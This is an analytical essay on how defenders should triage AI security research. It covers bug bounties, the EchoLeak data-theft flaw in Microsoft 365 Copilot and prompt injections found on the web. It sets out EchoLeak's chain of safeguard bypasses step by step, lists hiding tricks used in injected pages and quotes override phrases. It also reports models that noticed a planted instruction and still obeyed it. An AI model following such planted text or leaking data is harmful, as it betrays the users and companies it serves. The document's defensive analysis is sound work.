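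Microsoft and Google both still accept reports of jailbreaks. Microsoft takes them through its reporting site under "AI derived harm". Google wants users to report them from within the product, and Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that these reports capture the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A security engineer can often close a flaw with one change to the code, but retraining takes longer and may not remove the problem completely.

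A paper reporting a jailbreak with a 100 per cent success rate could therefore earn nothing from either bounty, while a clumsy injection that unlocks one front door could earn thousands of dollars. This is a sensible way to spend a security budget, but it gives researchers little reason to report an incomplete attack, which someone else may later complete. Under its rules, Microsoft may also decline to pay for a type of vulnerability while it investigates broad mitigations, which could discourage reports about the weaknesses it most needs to understand.

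Bounties can also bring many testers to a product at once. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only hacking event for AI in Tokyo in April 2025, where testers submitted more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000 in rewards.

### EchoLeak, from a known attack to a fix

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an employee an email. Researchers had described this type of attack, indirect prompt injection, in 2023, and Microsoft cited their paper in its severity classification. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

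Researchers at the security company Aim Security spent about three months figuring out how Microsoft's Copilot worked. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how they got past its safeguards one after another. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, so the researchers wrote their attack email as if its instructions were meant for an employee and never mentioned AI. They also made the email appear relevant to many subjects so Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it when the employee asked a question.

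The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could see into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classifies this last step as server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw that Microsoft's red team had found in the video service.

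On Microsoft's published scale, the same injected email could have received three different ratings, depending on which of the other safeguards held.

| What the email achieves | Rating on Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|
| It changes Copilot's answer | Content-related issue |
| It puts private data in a link that the employee must click | Important |
| It puts private data in the address of an image that loads automatically | Critical |

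The language model failed in much the same way each time. Whether the result was an odd answer or a data theft depended on the link filter and the list of approved sites. A researcher could discover this only by testing Copilot itself, which is the best evidence for the red teams' view.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, and Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call Microsoft's response "emergency patches", which is hard to reconcile with a wait of at least four months. Gruss called the delay very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed it partly to the newness of the problem, because it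 took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives two severity scores. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Unlike the analysts, Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. The record lists no known exploitation, and Microsoft said the flaw hadn't affected any customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, where Copilot runs, so customers had nothing to install.

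### What outsiders learn from private tests

Microsoft's red team knew about this kind of attack before EchoLeak became public. Bullwinkel and colleagues published their paper in the same month that Aim reported the flaw. Their example of how to record an attack is a scammer who emails hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises messages, and they write that the team had used indirect injection in several operations to extract private data. But outsiders found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The paper doesn't list the products the team tested, so readers can't tell whether the team tested Copilot and missed the flaw or never tested it.

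Outsiders generally see little of what in-house testing finds. A bank that wants to know which published attacks work on office assistants would learn a lot from Microsoft's 80 operations, but Microsoft's paper gives only five short cases and no success rates. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater" because public definitions of red teaming are so vague.

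Red teams have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and Aim waited for Microsoft's fix before it published. Microsoft has released PyRIT, so other companies can run similar tests on their own products. Bullwinkel and colleagues list a standard way of reporting findings as an open question and offer their own format as a start. A company could still publish more about the flaws it has already fixed and the published attacks it tried without success. The failed attacks would be especially useful for triage, since they would show other defenders which papers they could put aside.

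### Tests that go out of date

A red team tests one version of a product, but companies change AI products often. A new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored, and a new connection to a calendar or payment system can turn a harmless injection into a serious one. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend testing again whenever an application's structure changes.

Fixing one flaw also leaves other routes open. In January 2026, Microsoft patched the consumer version of Copilot against an attack called Reprompt, which could use a single link to take over a session and steal data. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) credits the discovery to the security company Varonis. In August, Microsoft patched another flaw that Varonis had found in both the consumer and office versions. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft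 Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a crafted web address that could steal data and plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Both attacks began with a link instead of an email, so a fix for EchoLeak wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect to ever finish securing AI products. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models, and they measure progress by how expensive an attack becomes. They hope better engineering will make prompt injection much less common, as it did with buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers exploited heavily in the early 2000s. The three Copilot flaws show that this hadn't happened by August 2026, but they don't show whether such flaws are becoming harder to find.

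### Flaws in the model itself

Some findings aren't specific to one product. Microsoft 365 Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak, and Microsoft tells researchers, in its bounty rules for the consumer Copilot, to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. That rule is clear enough when a flaw affects one model, but language models in general have trouble separating instructions from data, and no single company can fix that for everyone. A bank that rents a model from a supplier can't retrain it, and the supplier may blame the way the bank built its assistant.

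*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that attacks on AI often exploit the models' probabilistic behaviour, which makes the flaws harder to classify, report and fix. Even within Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have to deal with them. If the weakness is "insufficient safety training", the team responsible for an email assistant may be unable to do much about it.

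The red teams make the product's owner responsible for the consequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues tell developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. OWASP similarly advises designing systems that stay safe when someone fools the model. A product team can follow this advice without waiting for OpenAI or anyone else to improve the model.

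EchoLeak complicates this advice because Microsoft had followed some of it. The link filter and the list of approved sites were both outside the model, and both failed. Engineers could find and close the specific gaps that caused those failures, but nobody knows how to close the corresponding gap in a language model. A company that uses someone else's model therefore has good reason to spend much of its red team's effort testing the controls around that model.

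## The sceptics: discount attacks that cost too much

A red team can show that an attack works on a product, but not that any criminal would bother to carry it out. Sceptics think defenders should first consider how much time and money an attack takes. Attackers have limited amounts of both, so they tend to use the easiest method that works. A defender who prepares for a difficult attack while an easy one still works has spent money on the wrong defence. On this view, most academic attacks can wait because there is an easier way to reach the same goal.

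The sceptics object to treating a result as a security problem before anyone has explained who would use it and why. They don't reject the research itself, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, helped invent the Fast Gradient Sign Method.

### Rules that real attackers don't have to follow

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined papers on defending classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Well over fifty of them used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen example and may change it by a distance of at most ε. The usual justification for this limit is that people mustn't notice the change.

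The team, four at Google Brain and one at Princeton, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey such a rule. They sorted attacks by what the attacker must preserve.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | No compelling example found |
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past software that recognises the broadcast |
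| The input must not look suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| The input must carry a payload | Sending spam or working malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face |

Viewers of an illegal boxing stream will put up with a cropped picture, or one filmed off a television screen. A defence against tiny pixel changes may do nothing about either. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it counts as a large change.

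Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Research papers propose putting carefully designed stickers on the stop sign. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing one anyway. The same ability would reduce the danger from stickers that hide a sign, although stickers that make it look like a different sign could still cause trouble.

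Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and don't claim to know all the facts about the systems involved. They reasoned about what sensible attackers would do and had few observations of real attacks.

### Old tricks on phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for such observations. They came from two universities and three companies: Meta, Norton and the AI security firm Robust Intelligence. When they presented the paper, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) traced the idea to a July 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

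They first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports at the time. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for the records of its phishing detector, which runs several image classifiers on screenshots of web pages. When the result for a page is uncertain, the detector sends the page to a human analyst.

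In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that imitated the 40 sites phishers copied most. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded had produced uncertain results simply because they were unlike the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

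| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added extra forms or images | 10 |
| Put patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

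The figures add up to 147 because some phishers combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. Nothing on the pages suggested that the phishers had used gradient-based methods. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers who can get results by blurring a logo will choose that over a method that takes more computation.

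### Facebook's four layers

Papers on evading spam filters often assume that a single classifier reads a post and immediately accepts or rejects it. A paper co-written by David Freeman, who worked at Meta, describes how Facebook's defences differ.

The first layer checks for automation, such as scripts and bots, so it tends to stop anyone who submits thousands of slightly different posts in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The third checks behaviour. A spammer earns very little from each post and so has to post far more than an ordinary user, which makes the account stand out. Only the fourth layer examines the content, and the deep learning models that researchers like to attack are most useful there.

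A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually can't tell which one stopped a post. Facebook might ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to solve a puzzle, or wait. It may respond differently to the same post the next time. Many black-box attacks use the model's outputs to improve an input step by step, so they work badly when those outputs are late, inconsistent or missing.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) uses the Facebook example to argue more broadly that the usual academic threat model omits the defender's ability to react during an attack. An attacker normally has to send many probing queries before finding an input that works, and those queries give the defender a chance to notice and respond.

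Facebook runs the system it describes and gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops, so its description is better evidence of how such a system is built than of how well it works.

### Why query counts are a poor measure of cost

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting its queries. This measure can miss some of the work, as a contest in 2021 shows. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the code so that seven detectors each gave every page less than a 10 per cent probability of being phishing, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. The organisers ranked contestants by successful evasions, then by fewest queries. Four teams got every page past every detector.

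| Place | Queries | Last submission | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky scientists used their knowledge of web pages |
| 2 | 343 | Day 41 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | Day 12 | One person used his knowledge of web pages |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

The winners' attack used about half as many queries as the third-placed one. But the third-placed contestant was the first to submit anything, on day 5, and finished a week later, while the winners submitted their final pages on the last day of the contest. Checking all ten pages against all seven detectors took 70 queries, so the winners used fewer queries than five complete checks would have taken. They had to think hard about each change because they could test so few.

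Apruzzese and colleagues compare two people over 42 days with one person over 12 and call this an eightfold difference, but 84 person-days is seven times 12. Even seven is probably too high, because the winners said they had waited to see how others did. Nobody recorded how many hours they worked, so we can't know from the contest how much labour the winning attack took, but it does show that an attack with few queries can take a lot of labour.

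The contest's rules gave attackers a reason to use few queries. Attackers on Facebook have a reason too, because each query may expose them. But if a criminal can query a detector freely without anyone noticing, 10,000 automated queries may be cheaper than a few days of an expert's time. A query count therefore means little without an estimate of the expense and risk of each query on the system in question.

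Simple methods also worked in a malware contest the year before. The winning attackers hid each of the 50 malicious programs inside another program and got them all past every detector, including the winning defence, which had stopped 77 per cent of the malware that contestants submitted.

### Three papers with a price

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning systems or defences against them. Only about 20 per cent of the 88 used a system or model deployed in the real world, and nearly 80 per cent tested a model by itself instead of a complete system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later explored that gap in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, with a survey of 271 practitioners.

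More than half of the papers measured cost in some form, usually the number of queries an attack needed or the performance a defence lost. Another 27 per cent didn't mention cost. Only three put a price on an attack. One gave the prices of projectors for fooling an object detector with light, some of which sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two added up the fees for querying commercial models, which came to a few dollars. According to the team's 2023 presentation, no paper counted the attacker's time.

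That omission can make an attack look much cheaper than it is. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in an online discussion that the expensive part is engineering a tool, not computing an adversarial example. The tool has to produce many varied attacks without leaving a common trace for defenders to find. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them on a large scale.

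Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that he and his colleagues had never expected to beat a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both men were partly right, because Berlin was thinking of criminals who attack thousands of targets, while many papers describe a subtle attacker with only a few targets.

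### Working out whether an attack pays

The paper ends with four recommendations. The first is that threat models should cover every component of a system and specify exactly what the attacker knows, can change and can see. The team would drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box" because papers use them inconsistently. For instance, only some papers assume that a white-box attacker has the training data.

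The team also recommends that companies help researchers by publishing outlines of their systems and offering bug bounties with clear rules, and that researchers release their code without fear that others will shame them for mistakes. Researchers had released the code for about half of the 88 papers. The team published its 100 phishing screenshots and the contest data.

The remaining recommendation, cost-based threat modelling, is the most useful for triage. A defender first judges how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. The defender then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to estimate the risk, and finally decides whether a countermeasure is worth its cost.

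Suppose a phisher expects to earn $5,000 from any campaign that gets past a company's filter. The costs in this table are invented.

| Way past the filter | Cost to the phisher | Cost with help from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the logo | $200 | $100 |
| Rewrite the page by hand to suit the filter | $3,000 | $500 |
| Train a copy of the filter and compute an attack on it | $12,000 | $2,000 |

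A phisher without an AI agent will blur the logo, so the company should deal with that first. The phisher can then rewrite the page and still make a profit. If the company stops that too, the remaining method costs more than it earns, and the company can reasonably ignore it even though it works. But it would be a mistake to look only at what attackers do today, because each fix makes the next-cheapest method more attractive.

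Defenders can do a similar calculation. If a bank faces a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it $500,000, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. A defence that costs $50,000 a year isn't worth buying, even if it works perfectly. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 2 per cent or 20. At 20 per cent, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year, twice the cost of the defence.

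Whether an attack is worth stopping also depends on who bears the loss. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a company that buys a malware detector, suffers a ransomware attack that the detector misses, and pays the ransom. The detector's vendor may lose almost nothing because its contract or insurance protects it, so stopping the attack can be worthwhile for the customer but not for the vendor.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to published cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. It examines whether an attacker with realistic goals would achieve them, and whether some other change to the system would reduce the risk more cheaply than a more robust model. In some cases, researchers had attacked a real product without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. Defenders can't tell from a maturity label of "demonstrated"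 whether anyone has a motive to use the attack maliciously.

### What the detector's records leave out

Apruzzese and colleagues claim less in their paper than in its title. They write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". An investigator who finds a misleading image usually can't tell whether its maker calculated the changes or made a lucky guess, and according to the paper, the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

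The phishing study also has a serious weakness, because the researchers examined pages that the detector was unsure about, and a really good attack makes a detector confident and wrong. In the 2021 contest, a page counted as a success only if the detectors gave it less than a 10 per cent probability of being phishing. Pages like that would probably never have reached the security company's analysts. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but it does little to show that they use nothing else. It also covers only one detector in one month, and the researchers picked out candidates by eye, which works better for blurred logos than for changes designed to be invisible.

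Later papers have relied on the claim without adding much to the 2022 evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect intruders on a network, cites Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. It treats this as a reason to avoid expensive defences, which may be the right decision.

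The focus on gradients can also distract from the larger issue of whether attackers search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This attacker follows much the same strategy as a gradient-based one without calculating gradients, so a company that ruled out gradient-based attacks might still face thousands of automated guesses.

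The sceptics can answer that their advice holds even if sophisticated attacks sometimes happen. As long as blurring a logo works, most phishers don't need anything better, so fixing that weakness is a good use of the next dollar. This argument is strong for criminals who want many victims at low cost, but weaker for a spy agency that wants one company's secrets, since the agency may gain enough to justify months of work. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even governments have limited resources, but those limits are so high that they rule out very few attacks.

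An attack that is hard to invent can also be easy to copy. EchoLeak took Aim Security months to work out, but anyone who had the finished email before Microsoft's fix could have reused it with almost no effort. Researchers who release their code, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, save other researchers a lot of work and may save attackers the same work. Defenders should therefore estimate how much effort an attack would take the next person to use it, which may be far less than its discoverer needed.

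### When expertise becomes cheap

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* came out in December 2022, before AI agents could write, run and correct substantial programs. Berlin argued that engineering made these attacks expensive, but AI agents are now good at engineering. An agent can read a paper, rebuild its method, adapt the code to a new target and keep trying variations after a person would have given up, so an attacker no longer has to understand every step.

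Researchers and security companies have already automated parts of this work, as CalypsoAI's attack-finding agent and the experiments by Nasr and colleagues show. But they can spend more on testing than a criminal would spend on one victim, so neither example shows that sophisticated attacks have become cheaper than simple ones.

Agents make simple attacks cheaper too, so the sceptics' argument still partly holds. In the invented phishing example, an agent cuts the cost of computing an attack from $12,000 to $2,000, but blurring the logo costs only $100, so the phisher still tries that first. Once the company has stopped the two cheaper methods, a phisher without an agent would give up, but one with an agent would make a $3,000 profit from the computed attack. Cheaper expertise may therefore have little effect on the attacks defenders see now but a large effect on what attackers do when those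 stop working.

Agents help less with access. An agent that has written excellent attack code still needs something to test it on. On Facebook, it would need accounts that don't look fake, its queries could expose it, and it would get the same confusing answers as a human spammer. Programming skill also doesn't give it the weights of a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

Defenders can use this difference when deciding which papers to set aside. They can still reasonably discount an attack that needs secret weights or thousands of queries to a closely watched system. But it is no longer reasonable to discount an attack whose main obstacle was weeks of expert programming, especially if the attacker can download the target and practise in private. Attackers can do this with the models inside many phone apps and with some of the filters that companies put in front of their chatbots.

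The sceptics' reasoning never justified ignoring prompt injection, which has always taken few resources. For other attacks, a security team should record which resource requirement led it to set a paper aside. If the attack needed a specialist, the team should check it again whenever a new generation of AI agents arrives.

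## Do attackers use what researchers publish?

Vendors hurry to block a published attack because they expect someone to use it, whereas sceptics expect attackers to keep using whatever already works. One way to find out who is right is to follow an attack from its first paper to its first victims. Indirect prompt injection is a good test case because it is well known and easy to try, and attackers have had nearly four years to adopt it.

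### From a research paper to a scam advertisement

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. The uses they foresaw included data theft, fraud and the spread of malware.

The early documented uses were much milder. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 9,700 pages with instructions for AI systems in a web archive from October 2025. Older copies show that 5,672 of those pages already contained such instructions a year earlier. Unit 42 mentions job applicants who hid "hire me" prompts in their CVs, and scientists who hid requests for praise in their papers in case an AI system reviewed them. It contrasts these with the advertisement for military glasses, whose author was trying to get a scam past an AI reviewer.

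| Date | Event | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe the attack | 0 |
| October 2024 | Thousands of web pages contain instructions for AI systems | 20 |
| January 2025 | Aim Security reports EchoLeak to Microsoft | 23 |
| July 2025 | The Guardian reports hidden prompts in scientists' papers | 29 |
| December 2025 | Unit 42 reports the scam advertisement | 34 |

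Almost three years passed between the paper and the advertisement. The true gap may be shorter, because these dates show when somebody noticed an attack or archived a page, and criminals may have started earlier.

The advertisement is also the best evidence that a criminal had learned from published work. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on a single page. Some of the text had a font size of zero or sat far off the edge of the screen. A script decoded another copy of the command after a delay, so a scanner that checked the page as it loaded would miss it. Elsewhere the author replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones and repeated the command in several languages.

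The author had labelled the attempts in the page's code, beginning with "Layer 1: font-size 0 basic injection". The author seems to have been working through a list, which could have come from a research paper, but also from a blog post or a chatbot.

### What searches of the web found

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software first picked out pages with familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. The extra steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection.

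Google found many pranks, along with businesses trying to make AI assistants recommend them. Some site owners wanted to guide AI summaries of their pages, and others wanted to keep AI systems away. One site lured these systems to a page that sent an endless stream of text. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought most of these authors were experimenting or joking.

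The researchers saw few advanced attacks, such as the prompts for stealing data that security researchers published in 2025. They concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

They also found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The size of the archive also varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. If the rise is real and continues at the same rate, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3), but three months is a short period to project a trend from.

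Khodayari and colleagues did publish counts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They searched for 3,963 phrases, which they drew from research papers and industry reports and then expanded with variations. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections, on 11,722 pages.

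They call prompt injection widespread, but found it on only about one in 124,000 pages in the Common Crawl data. News coverage has exaggerated too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's report and another from the security company Forcepoint, described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

The number of people responsible is probably much smaller than the number of pages, because 54 templates account for 95 per cent of the injections. One template, an order to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts (roughly, separate websites), about half of all those affected. Another count found 1,017 hosts that sent an injection in a header called X-LLM, technical information that browsers don't display. The two groups are probably the same hosts, with one operator or one shared configuration.

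The next table gives the main purposes that Khodayari and colleagues inferred from the wording. Some injections count under more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make an AI system produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Stop it from reusing personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
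| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Make it run a harmful command | 157 |
| Steal information | 13 |

Only 13 injections were attempts to steal anything, and nine of those targeted the system prompt. Khodayari and colleagues class the garbage injections as offensive, but that is debatable, because about 80 per cent of all the injections were in content from the site's own operator, and an operator who tells a scraper to print random numbers may just want it to go away. Most people who use the technique on the open web seem to be site owners who object to AI scrapers, rather than the criminals Greshake and colleagues had worried about.

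Among older copies of these pages, the number with injections rises from 5,672 one year before the October 2025 archive to 8,600 three months before it. This rise doesn't show how fast the practice is growing, because Khodayari and colleagues looked up only pages that still had an injection in October 2025. They missed any page whose owner had removed an injection by then, so the earlier totals are too low.

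Unit 42 drew its cases from telemetry, the data that its company's security products send back. It reached a more alarming conclusion than Google, writing that indirect prompt injection "is being actively weaponized". Its examples include pages with instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through an online payment service, buy running shoes or delete a database.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two companies judge such pages. Unit 42 rated the command to delete a database as critical because of the harm it could do. Google found similar commands to delete files and thought they were unlikely to work. Unit 42's cases are good evidence that people are trying these attacks, but a severity rating isn't evidence that a serious criminal wrote the page or that any agent followed the command.

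### How often the planted instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether AI models would follow the instructions they had found. They chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked every answer by hand. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

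Models followed the hidden instructions in 3.9 per cent of runs when they received only the page's text (8 per cent for small models), but in 1.1 per cent overall when they received its full code. The code shows that an instruction sits in a comment or in invisible type, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. However, long pages of code also overwhelmed some models, which failed to produce a usable answer in about a fifth of those runs, and these failures shouldn't be counted as resistance to the attack.

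In six runs, the model pointed out the injected malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates apply to summaries. An agent that can send email or spend money might be more or less likely to obey, and the consequences would be worse. The test also used whatever people had put on their websites, most of it crude. Nasr and colleagues, who tailored their attacks to each defence, got past all 12 defences they tested. The two studies used different targets and definitions of success, so their rates aren't comparable, but an attacker who borrowed research methods could probably do much better than 1.6 per cent.

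Google's explanation for why so few attackers have is that they weigh effort against reward, and until recently even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. For example, a successful injection gains an attacker little if the assistant can only write summaries. If this is right, attackers have been waiting for better targets, and the long delay after the 2023 paper is a poor guide to how long the next delay will be. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI systems become more capable and criminals use agents to automate their work.

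### Model files and reports from practitioners

Attackers have also uploaded malicious model files to public repositories. Krawczyk and colleagues list examples from Hugging Face. The usual method relies on pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone loads the file. An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a pickle file without knowing anything about machine learning, and programmers knew about the danger long before people shared AI models this way.

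Academic papers on backdoors, such as *DeepPayload*, describe a harder attack that changes the model itself. There is much less public evidence of criminals doing this than of them putting malicious code in model files. But scanners can detect malicious code in a file far more easily than a backdoor in millions of numbers, so investigators would find the simpler attacks first even if both were common.

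Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of these, 24 reported that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. The researchers classed only five of these cases as attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Six others were data breaches, four were ordinary security problems such as botnets, and nine had descriptions that were blank or too vague to classify.

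Some of the five reports are doubtful. Two evasion reports concerned self-driving cars that had misread images, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third evasion report was about job seekers who spammed a system to improve their chances. The more detailed poisoning report described workers at a partner organisation who labelled training data. They felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the work, which they could do without reading any research on poisoning.

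Another respondent had seen users try different comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, then share what they had learned. This is effectively a black-box attack. It fits the sceptics' view that real attackers guess, although attackers who pool their guesses can learn a lot about a filter.

The survey probably missed some attacks. Fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and the rest might not have recognised an attack. The researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample can't show how common attacks are across industry. The survey also dates from 2022, before companies had connected language models to their email and documents on a large scale.

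### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that involved an AI tool. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. The trouble began in June, when one of the exchange's wallet engineers searched the web for a developer tool and ended up with a compromised one. Binance noticed the infection and gave him a new computer, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews for a post at a company that didn't exist, he downloaded a coding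 test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the use of Binance's own AI was the only new element of the hack. He described every other step as a classic method that required no AI model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post).

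Neither Constantin nor Segal explains what the attackers did with the tool, so it isn't clear whether they used a published attack on AI. They might have hidden instructions in a file that the tool would read while working for another developer. That would be indirect prompt injection, and by far the most expensive known case of it. But they already controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have given the tool orders in his name. In that case, the tool worked as designed and no one attacked the model. The attackers could also have exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool.

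Binance or an investigator could probably tell from the tool's logs whether the decisive instruction came from the engineer's account or from something the tool had read. Until one of them publishes that detail, analysts shouldn't count the theft as a prompt injection.

The rest of the case supports the sceptics, even though their argument should apply least to attackers like these. The hackers had months to prepare, billions of dollars to gain, and the resources for a very sophisticated attack on an AI system, but they spent much of their time posing as a recruiter.

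### Is research ahead, or are observers missing attacks?

The simplest interpretation is that attackers are years behind researchers. Scammers took almost three years to do openly what Greshake and colleagues had described, and most injections on the web are still crude. Criminals mostly have easier ways to steal money or data. On this view, defenders usually have plenty of time between a paper's publication and the first serious attack based on it.

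Alternatively, observers may be finding only the attacks they already know. Google started by searching for familiar phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues. The injected email in EchoLeak never mentioned AI, and the fake office policy in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues looked like a routine message, so a search for "ignore previous instructions" would miss both.

The choice of search phrases can also affect the conclusions. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections directly tell the model to drop its current task, and they advise defenders to deal with that pattern first. But many of their search phrases were versions of that instruction, so the figure partly reflects what they searched for. They acknowledge that their count is a minimum and may exclude disguised injections and those in other languages.

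Both searches also relied on archives of public web pages, where a careful attacker would avoid leaving an attack. Someone who wants to rob one bank would put the attack in an email or a shared document, which neither search could reach. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, which Google plans to study separately.

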